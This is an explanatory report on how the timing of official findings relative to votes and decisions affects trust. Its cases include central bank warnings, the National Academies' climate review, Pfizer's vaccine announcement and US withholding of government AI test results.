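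In *Central Bank Communication on Financial Stability*, Born, Ehrmann and Fratzscher (2014) studied how such communication affects stock markets. They collected more than 1,000 reports, speeches and interviews from 37 central banks, spanning 14 years, and classified how optimistic or pessimistic each one was. They compared share prices, particularly those of financial companies, before and after publication. The reports moved prices in the direction of the central bank's assessment, sometimes for weeks, and tended to reduce market volatility.

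Speeches and interviews had little effect on prices in calm periods and did not reduce volatility, but they moved markets substantially during the financial crisis of 2007 to 2010. One likely reason is that officials can choose when to speak, whereas reports follow a schedule, so in a crisis a governor's decision to speak may itself be news.

This mildly supports putting AI risk assessments on a regular schedule, as METR intends for its *Frontier Risk Report*, since investors seem to have learned from scheduled warnings without panicking. It is also a reason to be careful with unscheduled warnings, because an audience may react to the decision to issue one as well as to its content.

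The study is a limited guide to AI findings because share prices show whether investors found a report informative, not whether it was right or whether anyone acted on it. Before the 2008 crisis, most financial stability reports were broadly reassuring about their own countries' banks. Publishing on a regular schedule did not correct this, and may even have encouraged readers to treat the reports as routine.

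The Bank of England applies a silent period to these judgements too, from the day its Financial Policy Committee meets until the Bank publishes the record of that meeting. The Bank's *FPC external communications code* gives the purpose as preventing undue speculation or volatility about the committee's deliberations. The silence is short and ends with publication, so it controls how a warning is released without keeping it from the public.

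### The Bank of England before the 2016 referendum

The Bank of England faced a harder choice before the referendum of 23 June 2016 on whether the UK should leave the European Union. Its officials believed that a vote to leave would threaten financial stability and might weaken the economy. Publishing this view would help one side of the campaign, but withholding it would leave voters unaware of what the Bank was already preparing for.

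The Bank published its view of the risks before the referendum. In March its Financial Policy Committee called the referendum the most significant near-term domestic risk to financial stability, and the Bank arranged extra auctions to lend to banks around the date of the vote. On 12 May, six weeks before polling day, Mark Carney, then the governor, said that the risks of leaving could possibly include a technical recession (two consecutive quarters of falling output). He said this at a routine event, the press conference for the Bank's *Inflation Report*.

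Campaigners for leaving were furious. Jacob Rees-Mogg, a Conservative member of parliament, said Carney should go. In June four senior Conservatives, including the former chancellors Nigel Lawson and Norman Lamont, accused the Bank and the Treasury of "peddling phoney forecasts" to frighten voters. Bernard Jenkin, another Conservative, told Carney that the rules for the last weeks of the campaign required him to stay silent. Carney replied that Jenkin misunderstood the Bank's independence.

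The Bank's defence was that the law made it responsible for low inflation and financial stability, and the referendum could affect both. It was also acting on its assessment, for example by holding the extra auctions, and had to explain those actions. Carney told members of parliament that suppressing a judgement that influenced the Bank's policy would have been political. This argument is strong for the financial warnings but somewhat weaker for the remark about a recession, because the Bank could have explained its preparations without such a memorable phrase.

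The warnings were partly right. The pound fell about 8% against the dollar the day after the vote, and inflation rose above the Bank's target in 2017. But the recession did not come. In August 2016 the Bank forecast growth of 0.8% for 2017, and by the following February it had raised the forecast to 2%. Andy Haldane, its chief economist, acknowledged in January 2017 that forecasters had been too pessimistic about the months after the vote.

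Supporters of the Bank can point out that it cut interest rates and bought more bonds in August 2016, which may have helped prevent a recession, and that Carney had said only that a recession was possible. Both points are fair, but they mean that almost no outcome could have proved the warning wrong. If Carney had given a probability, critics could have judged it later against the Bank's other forecasts. AI evaluators have the same problem when they warn that a model could cause serious harm, especially if the company adds safeguards in response.

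The episode does not show how much trust the Bank lost by speaking out, since no one can observe how people would have regarded it if it had stayed silent. If it had stayed silent, the pound had fallen by 8% and journalists had then found its private assessment, the other side would have accused it of political timing. The Bank's legal duties did not spare it from criticism, but they gave it an answer that an organisation with no official role would have lacked.

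### Rules that require publication before an election

Australia and New Zealand avoid the Bank of England's dilemma for information about the public finances by making publication compulsory. In New Zealand in 1990 and Australia in 1996, a newly elected government said that the public finances were much worse than voters had been told.

Australia's Charter of Budget Honesty Act of 1998 requires the heads of the treasury and finance departments to publish an economic and fiscal outlook within ten days of the formal start of an election. They take responsibility for it in their own names, and ministers cannot direct its contents. New Zealand's treasury must publish its update between 20 and 30 working days before polling day, and the department's top official must sign a statement that the update reflects its best professional judgement.

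Unlike a silent period, these laws rest on the premise that voters need official information most when they are about to choose a government. The timing leaves several weeks for opponents, journalists and economists to examine the figures, which is desirable under Gratton and colleagues' model. The legal duty to publish also removes the question of motive, since an official who releases bad news during the campaign is obeying the law and would break it by not publishing.

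Compulsory publication doesn't make a forecast correct, and parties still argue about what the forecast implies for their promises. Compulsory publication also works best for information that the government already produces. Treasuries forecast spending and tax revenue several times a year, so the pre-election statement mostly updates existing work.

The Dutch planning bureau (CPB) has calculated the economic effects of party manifestos before elections since 1986. Parties choose whether to submit their plans, and the bureau applies the same methods and deadlines to all that do. Eleven parties took part in 2017, and the CPB published the results on 16 February, four weeks before the vote. Geert Wilders's Freedom Party, then one of the largest, did not take part.

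For decades, under governments of different parties, the CPB has told voters which party's plans would increase the deficit, despite the risk to its reputation for neutrality. Equal treatment probably explains much of why it has kept this role, because each party that takes part receives both welcome and unwelcome results. In the experiments on trust in scientists, trust fell most when a source helped only one side.

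The practice also has drawbacks. Parties adjust their plans to do well in the CPB's models, and effects that the models cannot measure may get less attention. If an AI evaluator scored competing bills, legislators would probably tailor provisions to its tests. Still, an evaluator with a finding relevant to a bill could reduce the appearance of taking sides by explaining what the finding implied for the main amendments and for passing no law.

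### How far the comparison extends to AI

Most AI evaluators have no legal mandate. The Bank of England could cite its duties when Carney warned about the referendum, and the heads of the Australian departments can cite a statute, but METR can cite only its own promises and its contracts with the companies it tests. A contract signed before testing began could partly substitute for a mandate if it required the evaluator to publish within a set number of days of finishing, with no exception for votes, launches or share sales, though the company might still refuse to sign another one.

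Evaluators also lack regular data. A statistical office asks employers mostly the same questions every month, so readers can compare each figure with the last and have some idea of how large the next revision might be. An evaluator often designs new tests for each new model, and may find nothing worth reporting for months, then make two serious discoveries in a week. Holding findings for a quarterly release could mean that legislators vote without seeing one that was ready. But if the evaluator published only when it found something alarming, audiences might treat every report as an emergency, as investors treated governors' speeches during the financial crisis.

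Publishing on fixed dates, even when there is little to report, with a stated exception for urgent findings, would deal with some of this. The Bank of England's code is a precedent for the exception. It allows collective statements outside the normal schedule, but only the governor may deliver them. An evaluator could set a similar condition in advance, for example that two named people outside the project must agree that a finding is too urgent to wait for the next report.

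The date of a vote on an AI bill is also harder to know in advance than that of a central bank meeting or an election. The Federal Reserve (2026) published revised dates for its 2027 meetings in November 2026, and a country's constitution or laws usually limit when an election can take place, but a vote on a bill may move several times. A silent period of ten days before the vote could restart each time the vote moved, and a legislative leader who disliked an expected finding could keep delaying its release by rescheduling. An evaluator can prevent this by setting its release date a fixed number of days after it completes its own checks.

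A legislature could borrow the Australian approach without knowing the date of the vote. When a committee sends an AI bill to the full chamber, the law could require a public testing body to publish all the relevant findings it holds, and forbid a final vote until a few weeks later. Legislators would then have time to question the evidence, and the testing body could not choose when to release it. The law would cover only findings that the body already had and was allowed to disclose, so companies would still control much of the evidence unless the law also applied to them.

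## Science advisers before elections and pending decisions

Unlike treasury officials in Australia and New Zealand, science advisers often have no set date for publishing. A government may ask for their advice, a law may require it, or they may decide that a pending decision needs it. In the last case, critics can question why they spoke at all. In the best-documented recent example, the leading scientific institution in the United States produced a report on climate change in six weeks because a government agency's comment period was about to close.

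### The National Academies' climate review

In 2009 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) concluded that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. This "endangerment finding" became the legal basis for its limits on vehicle emissions. On 29 July 2025 Lee Zeldin, the agency's head, signed a proposal to rescind the finding. The EPA mainly argued that the Clean Air Act did not allow it to regulate in response to global climate change. As an alternative, it argued that the science no longer supported the finding, citing a Department of Energy report by five researchers who doubted mainstream climate assessments. The public eventually had until 22 September to comment.

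The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine are private nonprofit institutions that advise the US government under an 1863 charter. On 7 August they announced a review of the evidence gathered since 2009. According to *National Academies Launch Fast-Track Review of Latest Evidence* (Lowry, 2025), they would pay for the review themselves and publish it in September, "in time to inform EPA's decision process". Shirley Tilghman, a molecular biologist and former president of Princeton University, chaired the 16-member committee.

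The committee published its report on 17 September, 41 days after the launch and five days before the comment period closed. It concluded that the 2009 finding was accurate and that the evidence had since become stronger. In a press release, the National Academies (2025) described the evidence of harm as "beyond scientific dispute".

Missing the deadline would have had legal consequences and could have made an equally accurate report much less useful. EPA confirms in its final rule, *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026), that it did not consider comments received after 22 September. Under the Clean Air Act, people who challenge a rule in court can generally raise only the objections that someone made during the comment period. The Act makes an exception for objections that arise later, but the challenger must first persuade the agency that they are central to the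 outcome.

### Complaints about timing, panel and funding

The complaints began before anyone outside the Academies had seen the report. In August 2025 the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2025), which campaigns against regulation, argued that a fast-track study meant to influence a rule undermined the Academies' legitimacy. James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, opened an investigation on 3 September. Republican leaders of the House Science Committee sent their own letters in April 2026. Comer wrote again on 28 August 2026, after the Academies had given his committee nearly 1,500 pages of documents. These critics usually combine complaints about timing, panel selection and funding, but the evidence for each is different.

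The House Oversight Committee's *Comer Investigates the National Academy of Sciences for Undermining the EPA* (2025) reports Comer's allegation that reviewing 16 years of evidence so quickly suggested a predetermined result. In a second letter, Comer (2026) also alleged that the Academies had rushed to publish before the comment deadline and wanted to help people who would sue the EPA. An internal funding request had listed "the Courts" and Congress among the intended audiences.

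The Academies were open about why they hurried. Zhang (2025), in *National Academies Report Affirms Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding*, a news article from the American Institute of Physics, reports that speakers at the launch event said they had fast-tracked the study to meet the EPA's deadline and that the Clean Air Act requires the EPA to consider the Academies' input. Strictly speaking, this was strategic timing, because the Academies chose the date for its effect on a decision. But it was very different from finishing a report and then looking for the most damaging day to release it, because the Academies announced the month and the reason at the start, and the EPA itself had set the deadline and invited evidence.

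Part of Comer's case that the result was predetermined depends on a mistake about dates. His second letter attributes the phrase "beyond scientific dispute" to the August press release announcing the review, but that release contains no conclusion. The phrase comes from the September release that accompanied the finished report. Comer has better evidence in an email of 31 July 2025 from Marcia McNutt, then president of the National Academy of Sciences, who called the Energy Department's report "very biased" and its authors "climate deniers". McNutt did not sit on the committee, but she led the institution that chose it.

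Six weeks is a short time for a review, but hundreds of scientists had already assessed most of the evidence for the United Nations and the US government. Inside Climate News' *Fossil-Fuel Funded GOP Leaders Claim a Renowned Scientific Institution Has ‘Potential Conflicts’* reports that the Academies sped up the review by recruiting several people who had worked on those assessments. One of them, Drew Shindell of Duke University, said the committee had no disagreement about its overall conclusions. An AI evaluator answering a consultation in six weeks would seldom have so much earlier work to draw on.

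The complaint about panel selection would apply whatever the release date. The funding request had promised a committee without members who had "publicly taken strong positions" that might look political. Comer says that many of those chosen had done so, and that the Academies did not disclose some members' relationships with interested organisations. The Academies also rejected the scientist Inez Fung for the committee because of potential concerns about bias, but then used her as a peer reviewer.

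In their defence, the Academies can point to the range of people who took part. Harvey and Waldman (2025), in *National Academies backstops endangerment finding, risking feud with Trump*, note that the committee included a former consultant to oil and gas companies and a former Chevron fellow. One reviewer had led the US ocean and weather agency during Donald Trump's first term. McNutt contrasted this with the Energy Department's report, written by a group the energy secretary had picked without public comment. According to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, a federal court later declared that the group had broken the law on open meetings, open records and balanced membership.

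The comparison shows that the Academies used the more open process, but it does not explain the decisions about Fung. The reason may be that a reviewer has less control over a report than an author does. The Academies have withheld the documents that might settle the question, including minutes of closed meetings and staff discussions of conflicts of interest. They argue that the documents are privileged and protected by the First Amendment. Comer gave the Academies until 11 September 2026 to hand over the documents and threatened to compel their release.

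The funding complaint arose partly because the Academies tried to be independent. No agency had asked for the study, so they paid for it from two endowments. In his first letter, Comer suggested that private donors might be behind the study. In his second, he quoted an exchange in which McNutt sought support from Carol Cicerone, a donor whose name is on one of the endowments. Cicerone approved of using the money for a report "on the continuing need for CO2 reduction". It is awkward for a donor to describe a study's conclusion before the study begins, but nothing in the letter shows that Cicerone influenced the committee. Government money would have raised a different problem, since the government was proposing the repeal.

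If the Academies had waited until November, the questions about Fung and Cicerone would have been just as awkward, and the report would have missed the deadline. An evaluator planning to publish before a decision could prepare for similar scrutiny by applying its conflict-of-interest rules consistently and publishing the reasons for any exceptions.

### What happened to the rule

The EPA completed the repeal in February 2026 but dropped its argument about climate science. *5 highlights in EPA's big climate rollback* (Guillén and Chemnick, 2026) describes the Academies' report as the most powerful of the critiques the EPA received. In a footnote, the EPA said it was not relying on the Energy Department's report, partly because of commenters' concerns. It dismissed the Academies' report as not pertinent to a decision that now rested on the law.

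The review therefore did not prevent the repeal, though it may well have changed the stated grounds. Its effect is hard to separate from the effects of the lawsuit against the Energy Department and the roughly 572,000 written comments that the EPA received. The EPA had also preferred the legal argument from the beginning. If the courts accept that argument, later administrations may be unable to use the Clean Air Act to regulate greenhouse gases, however strong the science is.

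In *Eliminating the Foundation*, Kranz, Jenks and Dewey (2026) argue that the rule still depends on the scientific conclusion that emissions from new vehicles are too small to matter. In April 2026, states and campaign groups asked the EPA to reconsider, arguing that it had relied on technical analyses carried out after the comment period closed. If they are right, the deadline restricted outside scientists more than it restricted the agency. Opponents have also gone to court, but by mid-August the judges had set no timetable for the main arguments, according to *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026), a post on Watts Up With That?, a blog critical of mainstream climate science.

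It is also unclear how much the review harmed the Academies. Their leaders had already warned in 2025 that federal cuts might force them to lay off about 250 of 1,100 employees. In 2026 President Trump threatened their funding, but *National Academies backtracks on disputed climate science chapter, will review process* (Clark, 2026) attributes that threat to educational material about climate change. The material was a chapter in a reference manual for judges, which the Academy withdrew in August, as Scientific American reported. Comer's second letter presents this separate dispute as part of the same pattern of bias. An institution that depends on government money can face retaliation over any unwelcome finding, so careful timing offers only limited protection.

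### The 2018 US climate assessment

A 1990 law requires the US government to publish a national climate assessment at least every four years. Officials therefore have much less freedom to suppress an assessment than they had with a government report on testing AI systems, which remained unpublished after the administration changed in 2025. But they can still choose the release date. In 2018 they released the second volume of the fourth assessment on Friday 23 November, the day after Thanksgiving, when many Americans are shopping or travelling.

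Thirteen federal agencies contributed to the assessment, which had more than 1,600 pages. It warned that climate change could cost parts of the US economy hundreds of billions of dollars a year by the end of the century. Scientists had expected the release in December, around a large geophysics conference in Washington. Officials said they released it early so that it would precede that conference and the UN climate talks in Poland. Critics, including former vice-president Al Gore, accused the administration of trying to bury it.

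The official explanation is possible, because both meetings took place in December, but it doesn't explain why the release had to be on that Friday rather than the following Monday or Tuesday. Politicians' interest in the midterm elections doesn't explain the choice either, because both the original and actual release dates fell after the vote on 6 November.

If the aim was to hide the assessment, it failed. The story was on front pages the next day and on television for several days, partly because President Trump said that Monday that he didn't believe the economic findings. The accusation of burial also drew coverage, and there was little other news to compete with it. Friday drug alerts received less attention on average, but few of them had journalists who had waited months for them and a president ready to dispute them. A minor AI evaluation released on such a day would probably go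 unnoticed, but a major one that people were expecting might not.

The legal deadline has had mixed success. A law can make a missed date visible and give campaigners grounds to sue, but it can't make a government want the work done well. The administration of George W. Bush missed its 2004 deadline, and in 2007 a federal judge ruled this unlawful and ordered it to produce an assessment by the following May. In April 2025 the second Trump administration dismissed the scientists working on the sixth assessment.

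### COVID-19 vaccine results and the 2020 election

During the 2020 presidential campaign, Trump repeatedly suggested that a COVID-19 vaccine might be ready by election day, 3 November. Many Americans worried that the government would approve one too soon. In surveys by the Pew Research Center, the share of respondents who said they would definitely or probably get vaccinated fell from 72% in May to 51% in September.

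The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) responded by requiring at least half of the participants in a vaccine trial to be two months past their final dose before it would authorise the vaccine for emergency use. Most serious side effects of vaccines appear within about six weeks, so the wait had a medical purpose. It also made authorisation before the election practically impossible. The White House held up the guidance for about two weeks, until the FDA published the requirement on 6 October in briefing papers for its advisers. Trump called the rule a "political hit job".

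The FDA set this condition before anyone knew whether a vaccine worked, and applied it equally to every company. Both facts are good reasons to believe it was more than an excuse for delay. Officials surely knew the wait could affect the election, but a shorter one would have had political consequences too.

The safety rule restricted when the FDA could authorise a vaccine, but a company could still announce that one worked. Pfizer's chief executive, Albert Bourla, had said the company might know by the end of October whether its vaccine worked. Pfizer and its partner BioNTech announced on 9 November, six days after the election, that their vaccine appeared to be more than 90% effective.

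Pfizer had published its trial plan in September, so outsiders could compare the announcement with the plan. Independent monitors were to review the results for the first time once 32 participants had caught COVID-19. They could declare success if no more than six of those people had received the vaccine. If the vaccine were 90% effective, about three of the 32 would have received it, so it would probably have passed.

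That analysis never took place. William Gruber, a senior Pfizer scientist, told the medical news site STAT that the companies had decided in late October to drop it and had discussed the change with the FDA. Meanwhile, they stopped confirming cases and left participants' samples in storage. Testing resumed on Wednesday 4 November, the day after the election. By then there were 94 cases, and the monitors met that Sunday. STAT noted that the results would probably have been available in October under the original plan.

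The change was scientifically sound because a result based on 94 cases is much more reliable than one based on 32, and the FDA had doubts about such an early analysis. But waiting for more cases does not obviously require stopping the testing of samples. Trump accused Pfizer and the FDA of holding the news back to hurt him, and both denied it.

The accusation resurfaced in March 2025, when *The Wall Street Journal* reported that federal prosecutors were looking into a claim from the drug company GSK about Philip Dormitzer, a vaccine scientist who had moved there from Pfizer. In May, Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, wrote to Pfizer and Dormitzer. According to Jordan's letter, Dormitzer had told GSK colleagues that senior Pfizer researchers deliberately slowed the testing so that it would not finish before the 2020 election. Dormitzer said that his comments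 had been misinterpreted and that he and his colleagues had worked to get authorisation as early as possible. Pfizer also rejected the claim. The letter's second-hand account of a conversation is a reason to investigate, but it is weak evidence of what happened in October 2020.

Whatever the motive, the episode shows a weakness in promising to release findings on completion. Pfizer published its result within a day or so of learning it, but had controlled when that would be. An AI evaluator could likewise keep its promise and still release its findings after a vote by running the last test a week late. Publishing the test plan beforehand, as Pfizer did, at least lets outsiders notice changes to it. Explaining a change when it happens would be better still, because people are likely to hear an explanation given after the election as an excuse.

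The delay may have helped public trust. By late November, 60% of Americans told Pew they would get vaccinated. But by then they had heard that the vaccine worked and the election was over, so the figure can't show which mattered more or how people would have reacted to the same announcement on 30 October.

### British pre-election guidance

In the weeks before a British election, ministers and civil servants avoid announcements that could influence voters or look like campaigning with public money. Many people still call this time "purdah", though officials now prefer "pre-election period". The Cabinet Office, which coordinates the work of government, issues guidance for each general election.

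The guidance covers civil servants and applies similarly to the staff of many public bodies. University researchers are not civil servants, even when public money pays for their work, so they remain free to publish and talk to journalists. But government laboratories and publicly run institutes may tell their scientists to refuse interviews. The Science Media Centre, which helps journalists find scientific experts, has complained for years that cautious press offices apply the restrictions too widely. When they do, the public hears less from some of the people who know most about a subject just when politicians are making claims about it.

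The rule for official statistics is clearer. Regular releases go ahead on the dates already announced. A one-off release can go ahead only if statisticians published its exact date before the election period began. If they promised it only for a certain week or month, it must wait. This stops anyone from choosing a release date during the campaign. The same rule would be hard on an evaluator that made an unexpected discovery, because it could not have announced a date in advance.

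The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, is part of a government department, so the guidance applies to it. If it found a serious problem during a campaign, its staff would have to decide whether the problem was urgent enough to publish. METR and university researchers would face no such restriction, so the institute could be the most cautious participant in the debate even though it may have the best access to the evidence.

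### The 2017 ruling on air quality

A High Court case shows how far the convention can justify delay. By 2017 the UK had been breaking legal limits on nitrogen dioxide, a pollutant from diesel engines, for seven years. ClientEarth, a group of environmental lawyers, had persuaded the court that the government's plan to fix this was inadequate, and the court had ordered ministers to publish a new draft by 24 April 2017 and a final plan by 31 July.

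On 18 April the prime minister, Theresa May, called for a general election on 8 June. Three days later, the government asked the court for more time. It wanted to publish the draft on 30 June and the final plan in September. Its lawyer argued that releasing such a controversial document would be like dropping a bomb into the campaign.

Mr Justice Garnham refused the government's request on 27 April. He held that the pre-election convention was not law and could not override a legal duty or a court order. The guidance also allowed exceptions, and public health was a good reason for one. The government itself estimated that nitrogen dioxide contributed to about 23,500 deaths a year, or roughly 64 a day. Because local elections were due on 4 May and local councils would have to carry out much of the plan, the judge gave ministers until 9 May to publish the draft, but he kept the July deadline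 for the final version.

Ministers published the draft on 5 May, 34 days before the general election. They had asked for a delay of more than two months and got about two weeks. Voters could read the plan, and many campaigners criticised it as too weak. Publishing on time let people challenge the policy sooner, but it did not make the policy good. In February 2018 the same judge found that part of the final plan was also unlawful.

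The case concerned a plan that the law required, not a scientific finding that the government could keep to itself. Without the legal limits and the earlier order, ClientEarth would probably have lost. An AI evaluator that withholds a finding because of an election is unlikely to face a judge who can order its release. But an evaluator tempted to wait until after an election could still ask, as Garnham did, what harm would continue during the delay, whether the guidance really requires silence, and how short a delay would deal with the specific concern. It might find that two weeks would be enough.

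### Assessments on a schedule

Scientists can avoid many of these arguments by agreeing in advance when to report. The best-known example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the UN's environment and weather agencies set up in 1988. It has completed six assessments, the first in 1990 and five more since, each of which took roughly five to eight years. Volunteer scientists review published research, and governments approve the summary line by line. The panel aims to inform policy without prescribing it.

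No single election in one of the IPCC's 195 member countries can plausibly determine the date of a report, but governments still argue about the schedule. In 2024 and 2025 they repeatedly failed to agree on whether the seventh round should finish in time for a UN review of climate progress in 2028. Supporters said the review needed the latest science, while others, including India and Saudi Arabia, objected that a faster schedule would make it harder for developing countries to take part. With a calendar set in advance, governments still argue about timing, but they do so before anyone knows exactly what the scientists will conclude.

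The *International AI Safety Report* is a similar exercise for AI. Governments commissioned it at the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. About 100 experts contribute to each edition, with an advisory panel nominated by some 30 countries and several international organisations. They summarise what researchers know about the abilities of general-purpose AI, its risks and how to manage them.

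The International AI Safety Report is timed to come out shortly before AI summits so that governments have the evidence when they meet, just as the National Academies timed theirs for the EPA. The interim version came out on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul summit. The first full edition appeared on 29 January 2025, 12 days before the Paris summit, and the second on 3 February 2026, about two weeks before the New Delhi summit. This timing has attracted much less suspicion than the National Academies' did, probably because everyone knew about the summits long before the report's conclusions were written, and because the summits do not pass laws. Two weeks also gives delegates time to hear objections, while four days hardly does.

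The authors do not recommend policies. They may report that a safeguard works poorly, for instance, but they leave governments to decide whether to require a better one. Countries with very different policies can therefore support the same document. This approach also fits the experiments on trust, in which scientists usually lost less trust by describing evidence than by taking sides. The disadvantage is that a legislator with a vote next week still has to work out what the evidence means for the bill.

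A report can appear partisan even if it makes no recommendations. Bengio has publicly supported AI legislation, including a California safety bill in 2024, and a critic could use that against the report much as Comer used committee members' past statements against the Academies. Governments can also withdraw their support. *Time* reported that the United States had declined to back the second edition, although it had supported the first.

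### What a schedule costs in freshness

Scheduled assessments are partly out of date when they appear. For the first part of its sixth assessment, the IPCC considered only research accepted for publication by 31 January 2021, and it published the report on 9 August. A six-month delay matters little in climate science, because the main conclusions rest on decades of measurements.

A delay between writing and publication matters much more for AI. The writing of the first full *International AI Safety Report* ended on 5 December 2024, less than eight weeks before it was published. Later that month, OpenAI announced that a new model, o3, had scored far better than earlier models on some difficult tests of reasoning and programming. Bengio had to add a note at the front of the report saying that the risks might need reassessment.

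If the evidence in an annual report is two months old at publication, it is 14 months old just before the next edition, and a legislator who consults the report at a random time will find evidence that is eight months old on average. Publishing an update every four months, also with evidence that is two months old, lowers that average to four months. But each update takes experts' time, and more frequent updates give reviewers less opportunity to catch mistakes.

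Bengio's team adopted a version of this in 2025, after deciding that the field was changing too quickly for one report a year. They published a "key update" on AI abilities and their implications for risk in October, and another on technical safeguards and risk management in November. The updates are much shorter than the full report and cover only some of its subjects. Someone has to decide which developments deserve an update and when, which brings back some of the discretion that a schedule is meant to remove. An update shortly before a vote would be easier to defend if the team had said in advance what kind of development would lead to one.

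In August 2025 the UN General Assembly established a second international body for AI science, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. The General Assembly asked the panel for one summary report a year that is relevant to policy but not prescriptive. The panel presents the report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is due to meet first in Geneva in July 2026 and then in New York in 2027. The panel may also publish shorter briefs on particular subjects.

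The panel's founders set rules for choosing experts as well as for timing. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and members must disclose conflicts of interest. The founders thereby addressed in advance some of the questions that the National Academies faced only after choosing a committee. The United States nevertheless voted against the appointment of the panel's members in February 2026. A predictable date and a promise not to prescribe policy may reassure people who doubt a panel's motives, but they do little to persuade a government that objects to the panel's existence.

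## Government AI test results kept from the public

Governments also test AI models, and the officials who receive the results often decide whether anyone else sees them. US officials withheld results at the end of Joe Biden's presidency and have done so under Donald Trump, seldom explaining why.

### An unpublished red-teaming report

In October 2024, about 40 AI researchers spent two days at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia, trying to make AI systems misbehave, a kind of test called red-teaming. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency that develops technical standards, ran the exercise with the AI safety company Humane Intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, the researchers found 139 new ways to get past the safeguards of several systems, including Meta's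 language model Llama. They wrote a report, but NIST never published it.

Several insiders told the magazine *WIRED* for an August 2025 story that officials had withheld the report to avoid a clash with the incoming Trump administration. A participant hints at the same explanation in *unofficial publication* (2025), a post on a Williams College website, by noting that the date was January 2025 and telling readers to "draw your own conclusions". NIST and its parent department, Commerce, declined to comment, so all the evidence about motive is second-hand or anonymous.

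If the insiders are right, officials withheld the report without the new administration having to ask, because they guessed their next bosses would dislike it. They may have been partly wrong, since Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for the same kind of testing. The plan also told NIST to remove terms such as "misinformation" and "climate change" from its AI risk framework, which the researchers had used in the exercise, so the report could well have caused an argument. But the researchers had found some of the framework's categories too vague to be useful, a criticism the new administration might have welcomed.

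A former NIST employee told *WIRED* that publishing similar studies had been "very difficult" even under Biden, so the change of president may not fully explain why the results were withheld.

NIST could have justified withholding the methods for security reasons until the companies had repaired their systems. But company representatives attended the exercise, so they could start repairs immediately. NIST could also have published the number and types of failures without explaining how to cause them.

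### The halt to CAISI's reports

NIST also houses CAISI, which began under Biden as the AI Safety Institute and was renamed in June 2025. Its best-known reports are about Chinese models. In September 2025 NIST (2025) published CAISI's finding that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as American models did. MeriTalk reported that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, called the evaluation "groundbreaking" and credited Trump's AI Action Plan. In May 2026 CAISI estimated that the newer DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the most capable models.

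On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that set up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The order gave this job to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency, not to CAISI. A week later *The Wall Street Journal* reported that officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the administration implemented the order.

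The reason, according to the *Journal*'s sources as summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, was that officials were increasingly worried people could use advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons. CAISI would continue testing models and working with other agencies. A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the security reason, and said only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

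Members of both parties objected. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser on 26 June (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He agreed that the NSA should deal with national security risks, but asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe models.

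Ro Khanna, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, wrote to Lutnick on 13 August to ask why officials had blocked CAISI's reports (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). Khanna also complained that CAISI's recent evaluations of Chinese models no longer covered propaganda and censorship. Khanna was also worried about CAISI's leadership. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, had lost the director's job after four days in April, and Chris Fall, who replaced Burns, had resigned in July.

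By then, however, CAISI was publishing again. CAISI (2026) says it completed an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on 8 July and released it on 17 July. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint project with the British government's AI Security Institute, followed six days later. It appeared four days before the date by which Moonshot, the Chinese developer, planned to let anyone download the model, so potential users could read it first. An undated list of publications from NIST also includes an item on another Z.ai model, released in August, and new guidance on testing. Nobody has said publicly whether Budd's letter influenced CAISI's return to publishing.

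The Associated Press overstated the change when it reported in November that the unit had stopped publishing its research. Only the reports on American models are missing, and they were already missing before June. All the evaluations of individual models on NIST's list from the first year after the renaming cover Chinese models. The latest such evaluation of an American model dates from December 2024, when the US and UK institutes published their tests of OpenAI's o1.

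The halt therefore changed the public record less than the headlines suggested. CAISI may have had reports on American models almost ready in June, but outsiders cannot know because it does not announce evaluations when they begin. In Dye's model, this kind of uncertainty lets a manager hide bad news.

### A framework that only some companies could read

The June order also called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to advanced models up to 30 days before release. Officials said they had finished it by the 1 August deadline, but they did not publish it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) explains that the order classifies the tests and the threshold for including a model, but not the framework itself. When asked about this, a White House official said the government did not have to "broadcast" everything that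 was unclassified.

White House staff went through an AI model evaluation framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies on 4 August, but the White House would not release it to the public. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who objected to having "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Forlini could not establish whether the White House withheld the framework for national security, to avoid outside criticism or for some other reason.

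Parts of the framework leaked within hours. Sources told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that it covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. It excludes open models, which anyone can download. Companies that were not at the meeting had to rely on reports like the one in Axios, and Fortune (2026) reported that smaller AI developers were unhappy about this.

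On 1 September the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act. Its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) argues that the government is choosing which companies can release their products, without any oversight from Congress or the public. The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the administration later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

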